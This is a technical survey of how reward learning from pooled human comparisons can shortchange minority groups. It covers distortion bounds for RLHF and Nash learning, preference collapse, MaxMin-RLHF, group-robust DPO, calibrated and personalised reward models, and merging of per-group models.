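Giving a reward model more detailed features might seem an obvious improvement. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show that more detail can also expose disagreements that no single score can express. Let p be the true share of annotators who prefer one response to another, and let p<sub>φ</sub> be that share after averaging over responses that the features φ cannot tell apart. The loss beyond the unavoidable minimum splits exactly into two parts:

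$$\mathcal{L}(r)-\mathcal{L}^* = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_\phi)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_\phi \,\|\, \sigma(\Delta r))\big]$$

Here Δr is the difference between the two responses' scores. The term with p and p<sub>φ</sub> measures what the model loses by treating different responses as the same. The other term measures how badly a single score fits the preferences that remain visible.

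Suppose that three responses form a cycle, each beating the next by two-thirds to one-third. If the features can't distinguish two of them, the merged responses tie with the third, which hides the cycle. Equal scores fit the merged data perfectly, but merging adds about 0.057 to the loss per comparison. If the features distinguish all three, there is no loss from merging. But the best scores are still equal by symmetry, and the cycle now adds the same 0.057, so the extra detail doesn't improve the fit.

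Dong and colleagues tested the tradeoff on joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgments of chatbot conversations. As the features became more detailed, the loss from merging fell and the loss from fitting one score rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. They also derived a similar result for direct preference optimisation, so dropping the separate reward model doesn't avoid the tradeoff.

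If detailed features include all the information in cruder ones, a sufficiently flexible model could ignore the extra detail and do at least as well. The higher totals at high levels of detail therefore probably reflect limits on the scores or on how well training fits them, and they don't show that developers should prefer cruder features. The more robust finding is that some of the loss remains even with better features whenever people's combined preferences contain cycles.

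Such cycles may be common. Xiao and colleagues cite a result that, even with only three annotators, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 100% as the number of responses grows. Nash learning from human feedback trains the policy directly on pairwise preferences, so it doesn't need to fit a cycle with one score.

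## How much average benefit is lost by training on pooled comparisons

Pooled comparisons can mislead a developer even when they contain no cycle, because they don't record how strongly people feel. A group that cares a lot can lose to a slightly larger group that hardly cares.

Take two responses to the same prompt, with everyone's values on a scale from 0 to 1. For 51% of people, A is better than B by 0.1, and for the other 49%, B is better than A by 0.9. B is then better on average by 0.39. If each person chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model, the share of comparisons that A wins is

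$$0.51\,\sigma(0.1\beta) + 0.49\,\sigma(-0.9\beta)$$

With β = 10, A wins 37% of comparisons and the reward model correctly ranks B higher. Above a β of about 39, the model wrongly ranks A higher. For example, A wins 50.7% of comparisons with β = 50.

Annotators' mistakes explain the difference. At β = 10, members of the majority pick B 27% of the time because they see little difference between the responses, while the minority almost never picks A. At β = 50, members of the majority pick B less than 1% of the time, so a gap of 0.1 produces almost the same choices as a gap of 0.9. More careful annotators therefore make this reward model worse, whereas with a single principal they only make the better response easier to find.

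Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that collecting more anonymous comparisons wouldn't help. For instance, a population in which everyone valued A more than B by about 0.0005 would also choose A 50.7% of the time at β = 50, and in that population A would be better. Halpern and colleagues explain that this problem arises unless the chance of choosing a response rises linearly with the difference in value, which it doesn't under Bradley-Terry.

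### Distortion

Computer scientists who study voting have a measure for this kind of loss, called distortion. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, adapted it to language models:

$$\text{distortion} = \sup_{\text{populations}} \; \frac{\text{average utility of the best allowed policy}}{\text{average utility of the trained policy}}$$

Utility here means how much a person values a response, from 0 to 1. The best allowed policy is the one a developer would choose if they knew everyone's utilities and had the same limit on moving away from the reference policy. A distortion of 1 means no average utility is lost, and a distortion of 2 means people could get as little as half the average utility of the best allowed policy.

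The ratio depends on where zero is set on the value scale. If the majority in the example values A at 0.1 and B at 0, and the minority values A at 0 and B at 0.9, then choosing A gives an average of 0.051, while choosing B would give 0.441, a ratio of 8.6. If the majority values A at 1 and B at 0.9, people make the same choices and lose the same 0.39 on average, but the ratio is only 1.8. Large distortions are therefore easiest to produce when the chosen response is worth almost nothing to most people.

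With enough comparisons from one person whose choices follow Bradley-Terry, a reward model can recover the gaps between that person's utilities, so a distortion of 1 is achievable. Gölz and colleagues prove that this guarantee doesn't carry over to groups. If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

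when there are many possible responses, even with unlimited people. This comes to 1.08 at β = 1 and about 5 at β = 10, and for large β it is very close to β/2. As a plausible value, Gölz and colleagues suggest a β of about 4.6, at which someone would pick the worst possible response over the best one 1% of the time. The limit is then about 2.34.

The proof builds a population in which every comparison splits evenly. With β = 10, for instance, 31.6% of people could value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0, while everyone else values the special response at 0 and all the others at 0.1. The minority nearly always picks the special response and the majority picks it 27% of the time, so it wins half its comparisons overall. Every other pair also splits evenly. The special response has an average utility of 0.316 and the others have 0.068, but the comparisons don't reveal which response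 is special. A method can therefore only guess, and with many responses it will almost always guess wrong. The ratio of the two averages is 4.6 here, and it approaches the limit of 5 as the majority's preference gets weaker.

The model makes the strong assumption that everyone has the same β. Choices depend only on β multiplied by the difference in utility, so a careless person with strong feelings looks the same as a careful person with weak ones. If the 49% who preferred B were simply more careful than the 51%, their consistency would not be evidence that they cared more.

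*Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2026) studies people who rank responses without mistakes, so there is no noise to reveal how strongly they feel. It assumes instead that each person's utility is a weighted sum of d features of the response, with suitably normalised weights and features. The distortion of the best randomised rule then grows as the square root of d, however many responses there are, while any rule that always picks a single winner has a distortion at least on the order of d². This helps somewhat when a few features capture what people care about, but much less for reward models, which usually describe text with thousands of features.

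### How far RLHF falls short

A reward model ranks responses by Borda score, so RLHF without a limit on drift always gives the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues prove that, when β is large, the distortion of this kind of RLHF is at least about β, which is twice the unavoidable amount. The distortion is never more than the square of the unavoidable amount, which is about 5.5 at β = 4.6. In their analysis, direct preference optimisation has the same distortion as RLHF.

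These results also apply to Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting Bradley-Terry scores to users' votes. In the worst case, the top-ranked model could be about β times less useful to the average user than another model on the leaderboard.

RLHF can do much worse when there is a limit on how far the policy may move from the reference policy. *Distortion of AI Alignment* sets this limit as a fixed cap on the KL divergence, which it shows is equivalent to the usual penalty with weight λ. Only the order of the scores matters without a cap, but *The Sign Estimator* (2025) points out that getting the order right is generally not enough with one, because the sizes of the gaps also affect the policy. The cap can also rule out the response that the reward model gets right and leave a choice between responses that it gets wrong.

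Gölz and colleagues construct such a case with three responses. As an illustration, suppose β is 10. For 99.9% of people, a is worth 0.1, b is worth 0 and c is worth 1. For the other 0.1%, b is worth 1 and the others are worth 0. The developer's comparisons include c 2,000 times as often as a or b, so nearly all the evidence about a and b comes from comparisons with c. Both lose almost all of these, but b wins about 0.10% of them and a only 0.06%, because a few people strongly prefer b. The reward model therefore scores b above a, although people would choose a over b 73% of the time in a direct comparison.

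This matters only when the policy can't give c often. Suppose the reference policy gives a and b about half the time each, and c so rarely that no policy within the cap can give it often. RLHF then shifts nearly all the probability to b, which has an average utility of 0.001, even though a has an average of 0.1. People get about a hundredth of the average utility that was possible. In constructions like this, the distortion grows exponentially with β. If the developer doesn't draw the two responses in each comparison independently, the distortion can be unbounded at any β.

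### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

Nash learning from human feedback, which trains on pairwise preferences without fitting scores, does better in theory. It treats alignment as a game between two policies. Each policy produces a response, and the one whose response people prefer wins. The method looks for a policy π that does as well as possible against its toughest opponent:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

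Both players must stay within the same cap. In practice, developers approach the solution through self-play, training a model against opponents based on its earlier versions.

Without a cap, the solution for a single prompt is a maximal lottery, a voting rule that Peter Fishburn developed in the 1980s. It assigns probabilities to the responses so that no response or mix of responses would beat it on average. If one response beats every other by a majority, it gets all the probability. If the majority preferences form a cycle, the lottery usually mixes the responses in that cycle.

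Among the 23 people whose rankings produced three different winners under three voting rules, A beat B by one vote, B beat C by three, and C beat A by seven. The maximal lottery picks A with probability 3/11, B with 7/11 and C with 1/11. Against A, B's one-vote loss has seven times the weight of C's seven-vote win, so the two cancel out. The margins also cancel out against B and against C. According to Halpern and colleagues, adding exact duplicates of a response doesn't affect the result, although adding near-duplicates can.

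Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning matches the unavoidable distortion exactly, for any reference policy, any cap and any way of choosing which pairs people compare. The proof is short. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against every allowed policy, including the one with the highest average utility. For any two utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

$$\sigma\big(\beta(u-v)\big)-\tfrac12 \;\le\; \beta\left(\tfrac14\,u-\ell v\right), \qquad \ell=\frac{\sigma(\beta)-\frac12}{\beta}$$

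Let u be a person's utility for the Nash policy's response and v their utility for the best policy's response. The left-hand side is at least zero when averaged over people and responses, so the Nash policy's average utility is at least 4ℓ times the best possible. The distortion is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ), the same as the lower limit. At β = 10, Nash learning always achieves at least a fifth of the best possible average utility.

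This guarantee covers the worst case, but Nash learning still doesn't account for how strongly people feel. With only A and B to choose from and β at 50, it would also choose A every time, because A wins 50.7% of comparisons. The resulting ratio of 8.6 is well below the guaranteed maximum of 25. Its advantage over RLHF is that a developer's choice of which pairs to collect can't make it go badly wrong.

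### When the comparisons come from the reference policy

The exponential loss depends on the comparisons being full of a response that the reference policy almost never gives. Gölz and colleagues noted this, and left open what happens when the comparisons match the reference policy. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) analyses RLHF with reward clipping, which cuts off extreme scores before policy training. The paper defines B as an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between how often a response appears in the comparisons and how often the reference policy gives it. In a representative range of KL weights, the distortion grows roughly in proportion to β × B. When the comparisons match the reference policy, the distortion is at most a constant times β, which is the best possible order of growth.

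The main results, for large β, are as follows:

| Method | How people's comparisons arise | Cap or penalty on drift | Worst-case distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | One per person | Any | At least about β/2 |
| RLHF | Independent draws | None | Between about β and β²/4 |
| RLHF | Independent draws that may not match the reference policy | Yes | Can grow exponentially with β |
| RLHF | The two responses may be drawn together | Yes | Can be unbounded |
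| RLHF with clipping | Independent draws from the reference policy | Yes | At most a constant times β |
| Nash learning | Any of these | Any | About β/2 |

The two papers don't conflict. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that the loss is relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme, and the mismatch in the example with a, b and c is extreme. A policy within the cap can give c a probability of at most roughly 0.7/B, so B has to be above about 700 before c contributes less than b's average utility of 0.001. At that point, c appears in the comparisons more than 10³⁰⁰ times as often as the reference policy would produce it.

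Whether such a mismatch could happen in practice depends on what counts as a response. No developer would have one between broad kinds of answer, such as recommending car-free streets or opposing them. It is more plausible between exact texts, because the logarithms add up across words. If the comparisons contain another model's text, and the logarithm of the ratio averages 1 per word, B reaches 700 in a 700-word answer. However, a large B between exact texts may do less harm than the theory allows. Gölz and colleagues let every response have its own independent score, whereas real reward models learn from similar texts.

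Developers can meet the matching condition by sampling both responses in each comparison independently from the model they are about to train. But Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that this kind of sampling left out many of the values people hold. They used deliberately varied candidates instead, which aren't independent draws from the reference policy, so the reassuring result doesn't cover them. That doesn't show that varied candidates do harm, but a developer who wants both variety and a guarantee has a reason to consider Nash learning.

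Even when the condition holds, the result is only "up to a constant", which could be large, and RLHF's worst case is still at least about twice as bad as Nash learning's for large β. The result still supports the simple thesis, because under fairly natural conditions the standard method serves a divided population about as well, in order of magnitude, as any method could with the same data.

### Guarantees for overlapping groups

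Nash learning's guarantee covers the average across the whole population, so some groups, such as older users or experts, can still get bad results. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, October 2026) extends the guarantee to many groups at once by letting the model give different people different mixes of responses.

If the groups don't overlap, a developer can simply run Nash learning on each one. But someone can be an expert, a parent and over 60, and can only receive one mix. Training separately on every combination of 20 groups could require more than a million models, most with hardly any data. The method of Brodkey and colleagues needs only one set of probabilities and one weight per group:

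1. When a person arrives, the algorithm averages the mixes of all the groups they belong to, using the current weights.
2. The person compares two responses.
3. The algorithm uses that comparison to update every group they belong to, moving each group's mix towards responses that win and giving more weight to groups whose mixes are doing better than the average that the person was due to receive.
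4. After training, each new user gets the average of all the mixes the algorithm would have given them along the way.

Each group's distortion, measured against the best single mix for that group, then approaches the same limit that Nash learning achieves for the population. The number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group. The guarantee improves when the members of a group agree. If they share a favourite response and the cap allows the model to give it every time, the group's distortion approaches 1.

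Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people in six overlapping groups. A second test used six answers to the question of why the sky is blue, with ratings from Claude Haiku 4.5 under 16 personas. The algorithm saw one simulated comparison per person, and the researchers used held-out ratings to measure utility. These are the average distortions for whichever group did worst:

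| Method | Coffees | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Different mixes for different groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Same algorithm, one mix for everyone | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal probabilities, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

Training on all coffee drinkers' pooled comparisons raised their average benefit but left several groups worse off. For the worst-off group, it was worse than serving coffees at random.

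The losses were also far smaller than the theoretical limit. The comparisons behind the table followed people's ratings without noise, and in that setting the limit is infinite. With β at 4, Nash learning's figure for coffee was 1.27, against a limit for the whole population of about 2.07. One reason the losses were small is that the researchers kept every policy fairly close to equal probabilities, which limited how much any method could gain or lose. They also used short fixed lists of responses and did not test RLHF.

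The method requires developers to know which groups each user belongs to, in training and afterwards. It suits a chatbot with user accounts better than a city that has to choose one policy on car-free streets for everyone.

### What a second comparison reveals

The limit of about β/2 applies to every method only when each person makes a single comparison. A second comparison from each person can reveal which preferences the same person tends to hold together, which can't be learned from anonymous data, however much is collected.

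In the population where every comparison split 50-50, suppose each person compares the special response with two others and makes independent mistakes. The 31.6% who love it pick it both times, and some of the others do so by chance, so it wins both comparisons for about 37% of people. Any other response wins both of its comparisons for only 25%. A developer who keeps each person's answers together can therefore identify the special response, even though it wins exactly half of its individual comparisons.

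Halpern and colleagues describe several such results. Under suitable conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out which types of people make up a population and how common each type is. A developer could then optimise for the average benefit or for a fairer distribution. Asking people to pick the best of three responses can reveal nearly as much. The time someone takes to answer can also indicate how strongly they feel.

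Developers often already have several comparisons from the same person, because annotators such as the InstructGPT contractors rank several responses at once. RLHF and Nash learning can't use the connection between one person's comparisons, because both work only from the share of people who prefer one response to the other in each pair.

Using it would also mean giving up a principle that most voting rules satisfy, which is to avoid choosing a response that loses to every other by a majority. Gölz and colleagues show that the same limit applies to any method that rarely chooses such a response, however many comparisons each person makes. To do better, a developer has to be willing to choose one when a minority cares enough about it. In a population much like the coin-toss one, that would mean giving everyone a response that about 68% of them value at zero.

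## Training objectives that count groups separately

A reward model can reflect a population's split exactly and still lead to a policy that ignores the minority. Suppose a share p of people prefers response y to response z, and everyone else prefers z. With β at 1, the Bradley-Terry model captures this by scoring y higher than z by log(p/(1 − p)). Under the exact solution for the best policy, that gap gives

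$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(z)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)} \times \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

Policy training therefore raises the population's odds to the power 1/λ. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically set λ between 0.01 and 0.1, so the power is between 10 and 100. Raising the odds to such a high power almost eliminated the 20% who wanted current access in the car-free streets example. If the reference policy gives both responses equally often, even a 51/49 split becomes 60/40 at λ = 0.1 and 98/2 at λ = 0.01.

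In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the extreme form of this problem "preference collapse". They stress that it can happen even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. Nash learning wouldn't help, because without a cap it also gives the majority's choice every time.

Collapse does little harm when a council wants a single recommendation. A collapsed model can also present the range of views, if the response it converges on describes all of them. But it can't produce responses in proportion to the share of the population that holds each view, and a better reward model won't fix that.

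Researchers disagree about what causes the collapse. Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the KL penalty, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximising average reward and treats the penalty as only opposing collapse. The formula fits both accounts. Without the penalty, the policy would always give the higher-scoring response, so the penalty does encourage variety. But it also keeps the policy close to the reference policy.

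At λ = 1 the power is 1, and the policy would match the population if the reference policy gave both responses equally often, but it rarely does. When Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of responses to the same prompts, the reference model usually made one response far more probable than the other, possibly because a text's probability falls exponentially with its length. Raising λ therefore replaces an exaggerated majority with a bias toward the response that the reference policy already gave more often.

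Slocum and colleagues give variety and closeness to the reference policy separate weights, a and b. The best policy is then proportional to π<sub>ref</sub><sup>b/a</sup> p<sup>1/a</sup>, and standard training is the special case where a and b both equal λ. Setting a to 1 and b close to zero would reproduce the population's shares. In practice, a value of a between the standard setting and 1 worked best, because quality fell when a was large. Annotators disagreed on 37% of the comparisons in the dataset, and quality may have fallen because many of these disagreements were mistakes, which the policy preserved along with the rest.

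Xiao and colleagues removed the reference policy from the penalty. A small model trained this way wrote gibberish, so they restored the usual penalty for responses that the reference policy would almost never give. This version reduced the gap between the policy's preferences and the reward model's by 29% for one model and 41% for another.

These fixes still use a single reward, so they can't guarantee anything to a particular group.

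### Raising the score of the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) gives each group its own reward model. The paper proves a lower bound on how much worse a group does under a policy trained with a single reward model for everyone than under one trained for that group alone. With two groups, the bound is proportional to d(1 − s), where s is the group's share of the population and d measures how far apart the two groups' preferences are. If the groups make up 90% and 10% of the population, the bound is nine times as high for the minority as for the majority.

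Their method works as follows:

1. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each.
2. The algorithm assigns each annotator to the reward model that gives their recorded choices the highest probability.
3. Each reward model trains on the choices of its own annotators. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the assignments settle.
4. A single policy then trains against all the reward models. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average score and updates the policy to raise it.

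If r<sub>g</sub> is group g's reward model, the objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \min_g \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_g(x,y)\big] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The size of a group doesn't matter under this rule. Suppose one group values response A at 1 and B at 0, and another values A at 0 and B at 1. Without the penalty, the best policy gives each response half the time, whether the smaller group is 40% of the population or 1%. If a compromise response is worth 0.6 to both groups, the best policy always gives that response.

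The rule also needs information that comparisons don't provide. If a developer adds ten to all of one group's scores, that group's reward model fits its data as well as before, but the group will probably never count as the worst off. Somebody has to decide which scores are equivalent across groups, because the Bradley-Terry guarantee doesn't determine this even when it holds within every group.

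The experiments used simulated groups. In a small experiment with GPT-2, 80% of the annotators preferred film reviews with positive sentiment and 20% preferred short ones. Training with a single reward model produced positive reviews that were too long, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This disagreement is easy to resolve because one review can satisfy both groups.

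A larger experiment used a model with 7 billion parameters and used GPT-4 to simulate the annotators. A single reward model's accuracy in predicting the smaller group's choices fell from 70% when the groups were equal in size to 49% at a ratio of two to one and 42% at ten to one. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by the smaller group's preferences, chose each trained model's answers over the original model's.

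| Training | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 60.0% | 56.0% | 55.6% |
| One reward model, equal groups | 52.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| One reward model, ten to one | 45.1% | 46.0% | 45.0% |

The larger group did about as well under MaxMin-RLHF as under a single reward model, so protecting the minority did not noticeably hurt the majority here. However, Chakraborty and colleagues ran their clustering on users split evenly between the groups, so the fairest comparison is with the middle row. The advantage is then 2 to 8 percentage points, and with only 50 test prompts, chance could easily move a figure by 7 points. The procedure runs and can find clearly separated groups, but these results are weak evidence that it serves real minorities better. *MPO* (2025) adds that training several reward models and balancing them during reinforcement learning takes a lot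 of compute and is unstable.

### Reweighting groups during direct optimisation

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, avoid separate reward models by changing direct preference optimisation. (Their method shares its initials with group relative policy optimisation, but the two are unrelated.) The developer labels each comparison with the annotator's group and adds that label to the prompt. Training then minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest loss:

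$$\min_\pi \; \max_g \; \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi, \mathcal{D}_g)$$

Here 𝒟<sub>g</sub> is group g's data. Each group has a weight w<sub>g</sub>, and the weights add up to one. When the algorithm draws a comparison from group g, it multiplies w<sub>g</sub> by

$$\exp\!\left(c \times \frac{N}{N_g} \times \text{loss}\right)$$

and rescales all the weights. N is the total number of comparisons, N<sub>g</sub> is the number from group g, and c is a step size. The factor N/N<sub>g</sub> makes up for drawing small groups less often. The algorithm then updates the policy, with a larger step if the group's weight is high. Groups that the policy keeps getting wrong therefore gain influence over it.

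Because the prompt includes the group, the policy can answer different groups differently, and a sufficiently flexible policy would never have to favor one group at another's expense. Ramesh and colleagues prove that, without limits on the policy, the best policy for the worst-off group is the same as the best policy for the average. Their method therefore matters only when data, training time or the model's capacity is limited. It divides training effort among groups but doesn't resolve conflicts between them.

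The researchers tested the reweighting method on opinion surveys from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 questions per country, using a model with 2 billion parameters and a variant of direct preference optimisation. Reweighting improved accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between countries. But they counted each country's most popular answer as the preferred response and a random other answer as the rejected one, so the training data left out the preferences of minorities within each country. A question that split Egyptians 51 to 49 was treated the same as one on which 95% agreed.

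Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the method offers little when groups are equally large and equally hard to learn, and that focusing on the worst case can reduce average performance. They suggest mixing the two objectives but leave the proportions to the developer.

A developer could also keep the objective unchanged and build the priorities into the data, as Ding and colleagues did before running ordinary direct preference optimisation. In their experiments, using human labels to correct biases in AI-generated labels helped the worst-served people.

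### A small set of rewards without group labels

Group labels are often missing, and people with the same label disagree. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, therefore do without them. They train several reward models, r<sub>1</sub> to r<sub>k</sub>, with weights w<sub>1</sub> to w<sub>k</sub> that add up to one. For any two responses, the weighted share of reward models that score y above z should match the share of annotators who prefer y:

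$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,y) > r_j(x,z)\big] \;\approx\; P(y \succ z \mid x)$$

The sum is the total weight of the reward models that rank y higher. The calibration error is the average squared difference between the two sides.

The number of reward models needed to reach an error of ε grows in proportion to 1/ε, however many people there are. The reason is much the same as for opinion polls. If a developer knew everyone's true reward function and drew 25 people at random, the expected squared error would be at most 0.01, or a typical error of 10 percentage points.

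Nobody knows those reward functions, though, and Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable (NP-hard) even for one prompt, so they use a shortcut that adds reward models one at a time. The first model trains on the shares of annotators who preferred each response, and each later model trains on the remaining error. The algorithm readjusts all the weights after each addition.

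They tested this on four datasets in which several annotators, some of them simulated, had judged every pair. Sets of two to four reward models usually had a lower calibration error than any single reward model that only picks a winner. This is a fairly weak baseline. When annotators split 63 to 37, a model that always picks the majority's choice has a squared error of 0.137, but an ordinary Bradley-Terry model could predict the split exactly. The main advantage comes in policy training, which exaggerates small differences in a single reward. With several rewards, each policy can collapse onto the response its reward model scores highest, and the policies together still preserve the disagreement. The researchers showed that their reward models ranked new responses differently, but they didn't train the policies.

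A developer could use such policies for any of the three pluralistic objectives by showing all their answers, letting a user choose a policy, or drawing one at random according to the weights. Running several models takes more compute than running one, unless the developer merges their parameters into one model.

Calibration has a serious limitation, because different populations can produce identical comparisons. Suppose half the residents rank broad expansion of car-free streets first, exemptions second and current access third, and the other half rank them in reverse. Residents then split 50 to 50 on every pair. Two equally weighted reward models would match those splits, and so be perfectly calibrated, if one ranked exemptions first, broad expansion second and current access third, and the other ranked them in reverse. But policies trained on these rewards would recommend exemptions,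 which is nobody's first choice, and never recommend broad expansion, the first choice of half the city. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that developers can't identify the true groups or their favourites from comparisons of pairs, and would need rankings or choices from larger sets.

They also prove that a developer can remove the reward models that differ most from the population without losing much calibration. This could exclude dangerous views, but it could also exclude the unusual, harmless views of a small minority.

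### Personalised reward models

Other methods model each person separately. Fitting a full reward model to every user would take far too much data, so these methods share most of what they learn between users. *PAL* (2024) learns a few prototypes p<sub>1</sub>, …, p<sub>K</sub>, which are points in the same space as the model's internal representations of responses. Each user i has an ideal point that mixes them:

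$$a_i = w_{i1}\,p_1 + \dots + w_{iK}\,p_K$$

The weights are not negative and add up to one. The model predicts that the user will prefer whichever response is closer to their ideal point. The same model can be used for a new user with a new set of weights.

Variational preference learning instead uses a handful of a user's comparisons to infer a short list of numbers that describes that user. The reward model takes those numbers as an extra input, which addresses the problem of hidden context directly because the model now has information about who the annotator is. Preferences also differ in strength, and *MixDPO* (2026) accounts for this by replacing a single fixed preference strength with a distribution.

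All these methods build on the standard pipeline, but they need different information about groups:

| Method | Parts reused | Parts added | Who defines the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | Bradley-Terry loss, reinforcement learning, KL penalty | Clustering, one reward model per group, a rule favouring the worst off | The algorithm, but the developer sets their number |
| Group Robust Preference Optimization | Direct preference optimisation | Group labels in prompts, changing weights | The developer, before training |
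| Pairwise calibrated rewards | Reward model design, ordinary policy training for each reward | Shares from several annotators per pair, training on remaining errors | Nobody |
| Personalised reward models | Training on comparisons through differences in score | A learned description of each user | Nobody, but *PAL* needs a set number of prototypes |

### Why predicting individuals isn't enough

A personalised reward model can predict most people's choices and still represent a population badly. Suppose 80% of people share one set of preferences and 20% have another. A model that predicts the majority perfectly and guesses at random for the minority is right 90% of the time. *MixDPO* similarly warns that common comparisons dominate overall scores, which can hide differences between subgroups.

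Matching the population's total doesn't solve this either. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, the model swaps an 80/20 group with a 20/80 one and still gets the overall split right. If someone used that model to predict each person's choice from their group, it would be right only 20% of the time. Wu and Bodhwani present this as a mathematical possibility, not something they observed in a real model. But pairwise calibration can't rule it out, because it checks only the population's total. A developer who offered each group its own policy would have to test each policy on members of the group it was meant for.

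Personalisation also doesn't settle decisions that people must make together, such as the city's plan for its streets. Halpern and colleagues add in their survey that personalised answers may reinforce what people already believe, which could make it harder for residents to agree on a plan.

### How well models represent communities

*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tested how well 17 language models could represent communities without special training. It used 12,149 questions built from 6,919 Reddit communities and gave each model a description of the community. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, identified which of about four replies a community would prefer 40% of the time, compared with 39% for GPT-4o, 37% for Grok-4 and roughly 25% for guessing.

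Predicting how a community would divide was harder. The researchers measured how well each model ranked the replies by popularity, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. The best score was 0.17. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 0.01, yet its predicted shares were closer to the real ones than any other model's. A model can get a low average error by predicting fairly even shares every time, so a low error is poor evidence that it can predict who prefers what.

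The models did much better when they were shown how a community's opinions were divided and had to pick the community from a list. GPT-4o chose correctly 84% of the time. Recognising a group from its opinions therefore seems much easier than working out its opinions from a description.

The newest models in the test date from 2025, so current ones may well do better. The target was also noisy. Reddit publishes only net scores, so Lin and Wei had to estimate the number of votes for each reply. A joke or an early comment can also collect votes without representing anyone's values. But accuracy was lower for communities with fewer subscribers, so language models used in place of human annotators may be least reliable for the small groups that these training objectives are supposed to protect.

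## Blending models or rewards to trade one group against another

A developer with a reward model for each group doesn't have to fix the balance between groups before training. They can train one language model per group and mix the models afterwards. The usual method is weight interpolation, which averages the models' parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If θ<sub>g</sub> is the full list of parameters in group g's model and w<sub>g</sub> is how much the group counts, the merged model is

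$$\theta = w_1\theta_1 + w_2\theta_2 + \dots + w_n\theta_n, \qquad w_g \ge 0, \quad w_1 + \dots + w_n = 1$$

With two groups and w<sub>1</sub> = 0.7, every parameter ends up 70% of the way from group 2's value to group 1's. Changing the balance means recomputing the parameters with a different w<sub>1</sub>, which requires no further training.

### Why averaging parameters can work

Averaging the parameters of two unrelated neural networks usually produces nonsense. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, relied on the finding that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model tend to stay connected, meaning that performance holds up along the straight line between them. They state this as a hypothesis about every reward R<sub>k</sub>:

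$$R_k\big(w_1\theta_1 + \dots + w_n\theta_n\big) \;\ge\; w_1R_k(\theta_1) + \dots + w_nR_k(\theta_n)$$

The right-hand side is what group k would get on average if the developer drew one of the models at random for each response. So the hypothesis is that merging the models is at least as good as this random draw.

Averaging the parameters of two groups' models can be much better for both groups than choosing one of the models by coin toss. Suppose each group's model is worth 1 to its own group and 0 to the other, and that value falls with the square of the distance from a group's favourite parameters. The model halfway between them is then worth 0.75 to each group, while the coin toss gives each an expected value of 0.5.

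Merging may also come close to training on a blended reward. Rame and colleagues show that when two models are close together, averaging their parameters has roughly the same effect as averaging their predictions. If the average is over the logarithms of the probabilities, the exact solution for the best policy gives

$$\pi_1^{\,w_1}\,\pi_2^{\,w_2} \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\; e^{(w_1r_1 + w_2r_2)/\lambda}$$

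which is exactly the policy that training on the weighted sum of the two rewards would produce. Real merging only approximates this, and the approximation gets worse as the models move apart.

### The original experiments

Rame and colleagues tested merging on summaries, technical questions, film reviews and chatbot answers, as well as on images and a simulated walking robot. For news summaries, they trained one model on a reward for completeness and another on a reward for factual accuracy, then compared merged versions of the two with models trained directly on blended rewards. They measured how far each method fell short of an ideal point, so lower scores are better. Direct training did better on news summaries, scoring 0.340 against 0.367 for merging. On summaries of Reddit posts, merging was slightly ahead, at 1.176 against 1.186. Merging needed only two training runs, whereas direct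 training needs a separate run for each balance between the rewards.

*Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to conflicting preferences. The researchers trained six models in three opposed pairs: answers for a schoolchild or an expert, short or thorough, and friendly or unfriendly. A simulated user picked one side of each pair, and the researchers merged the three matching models. Six models therefore cover eight kinds of user, and 20 models in ten pairs would cover 1,024.

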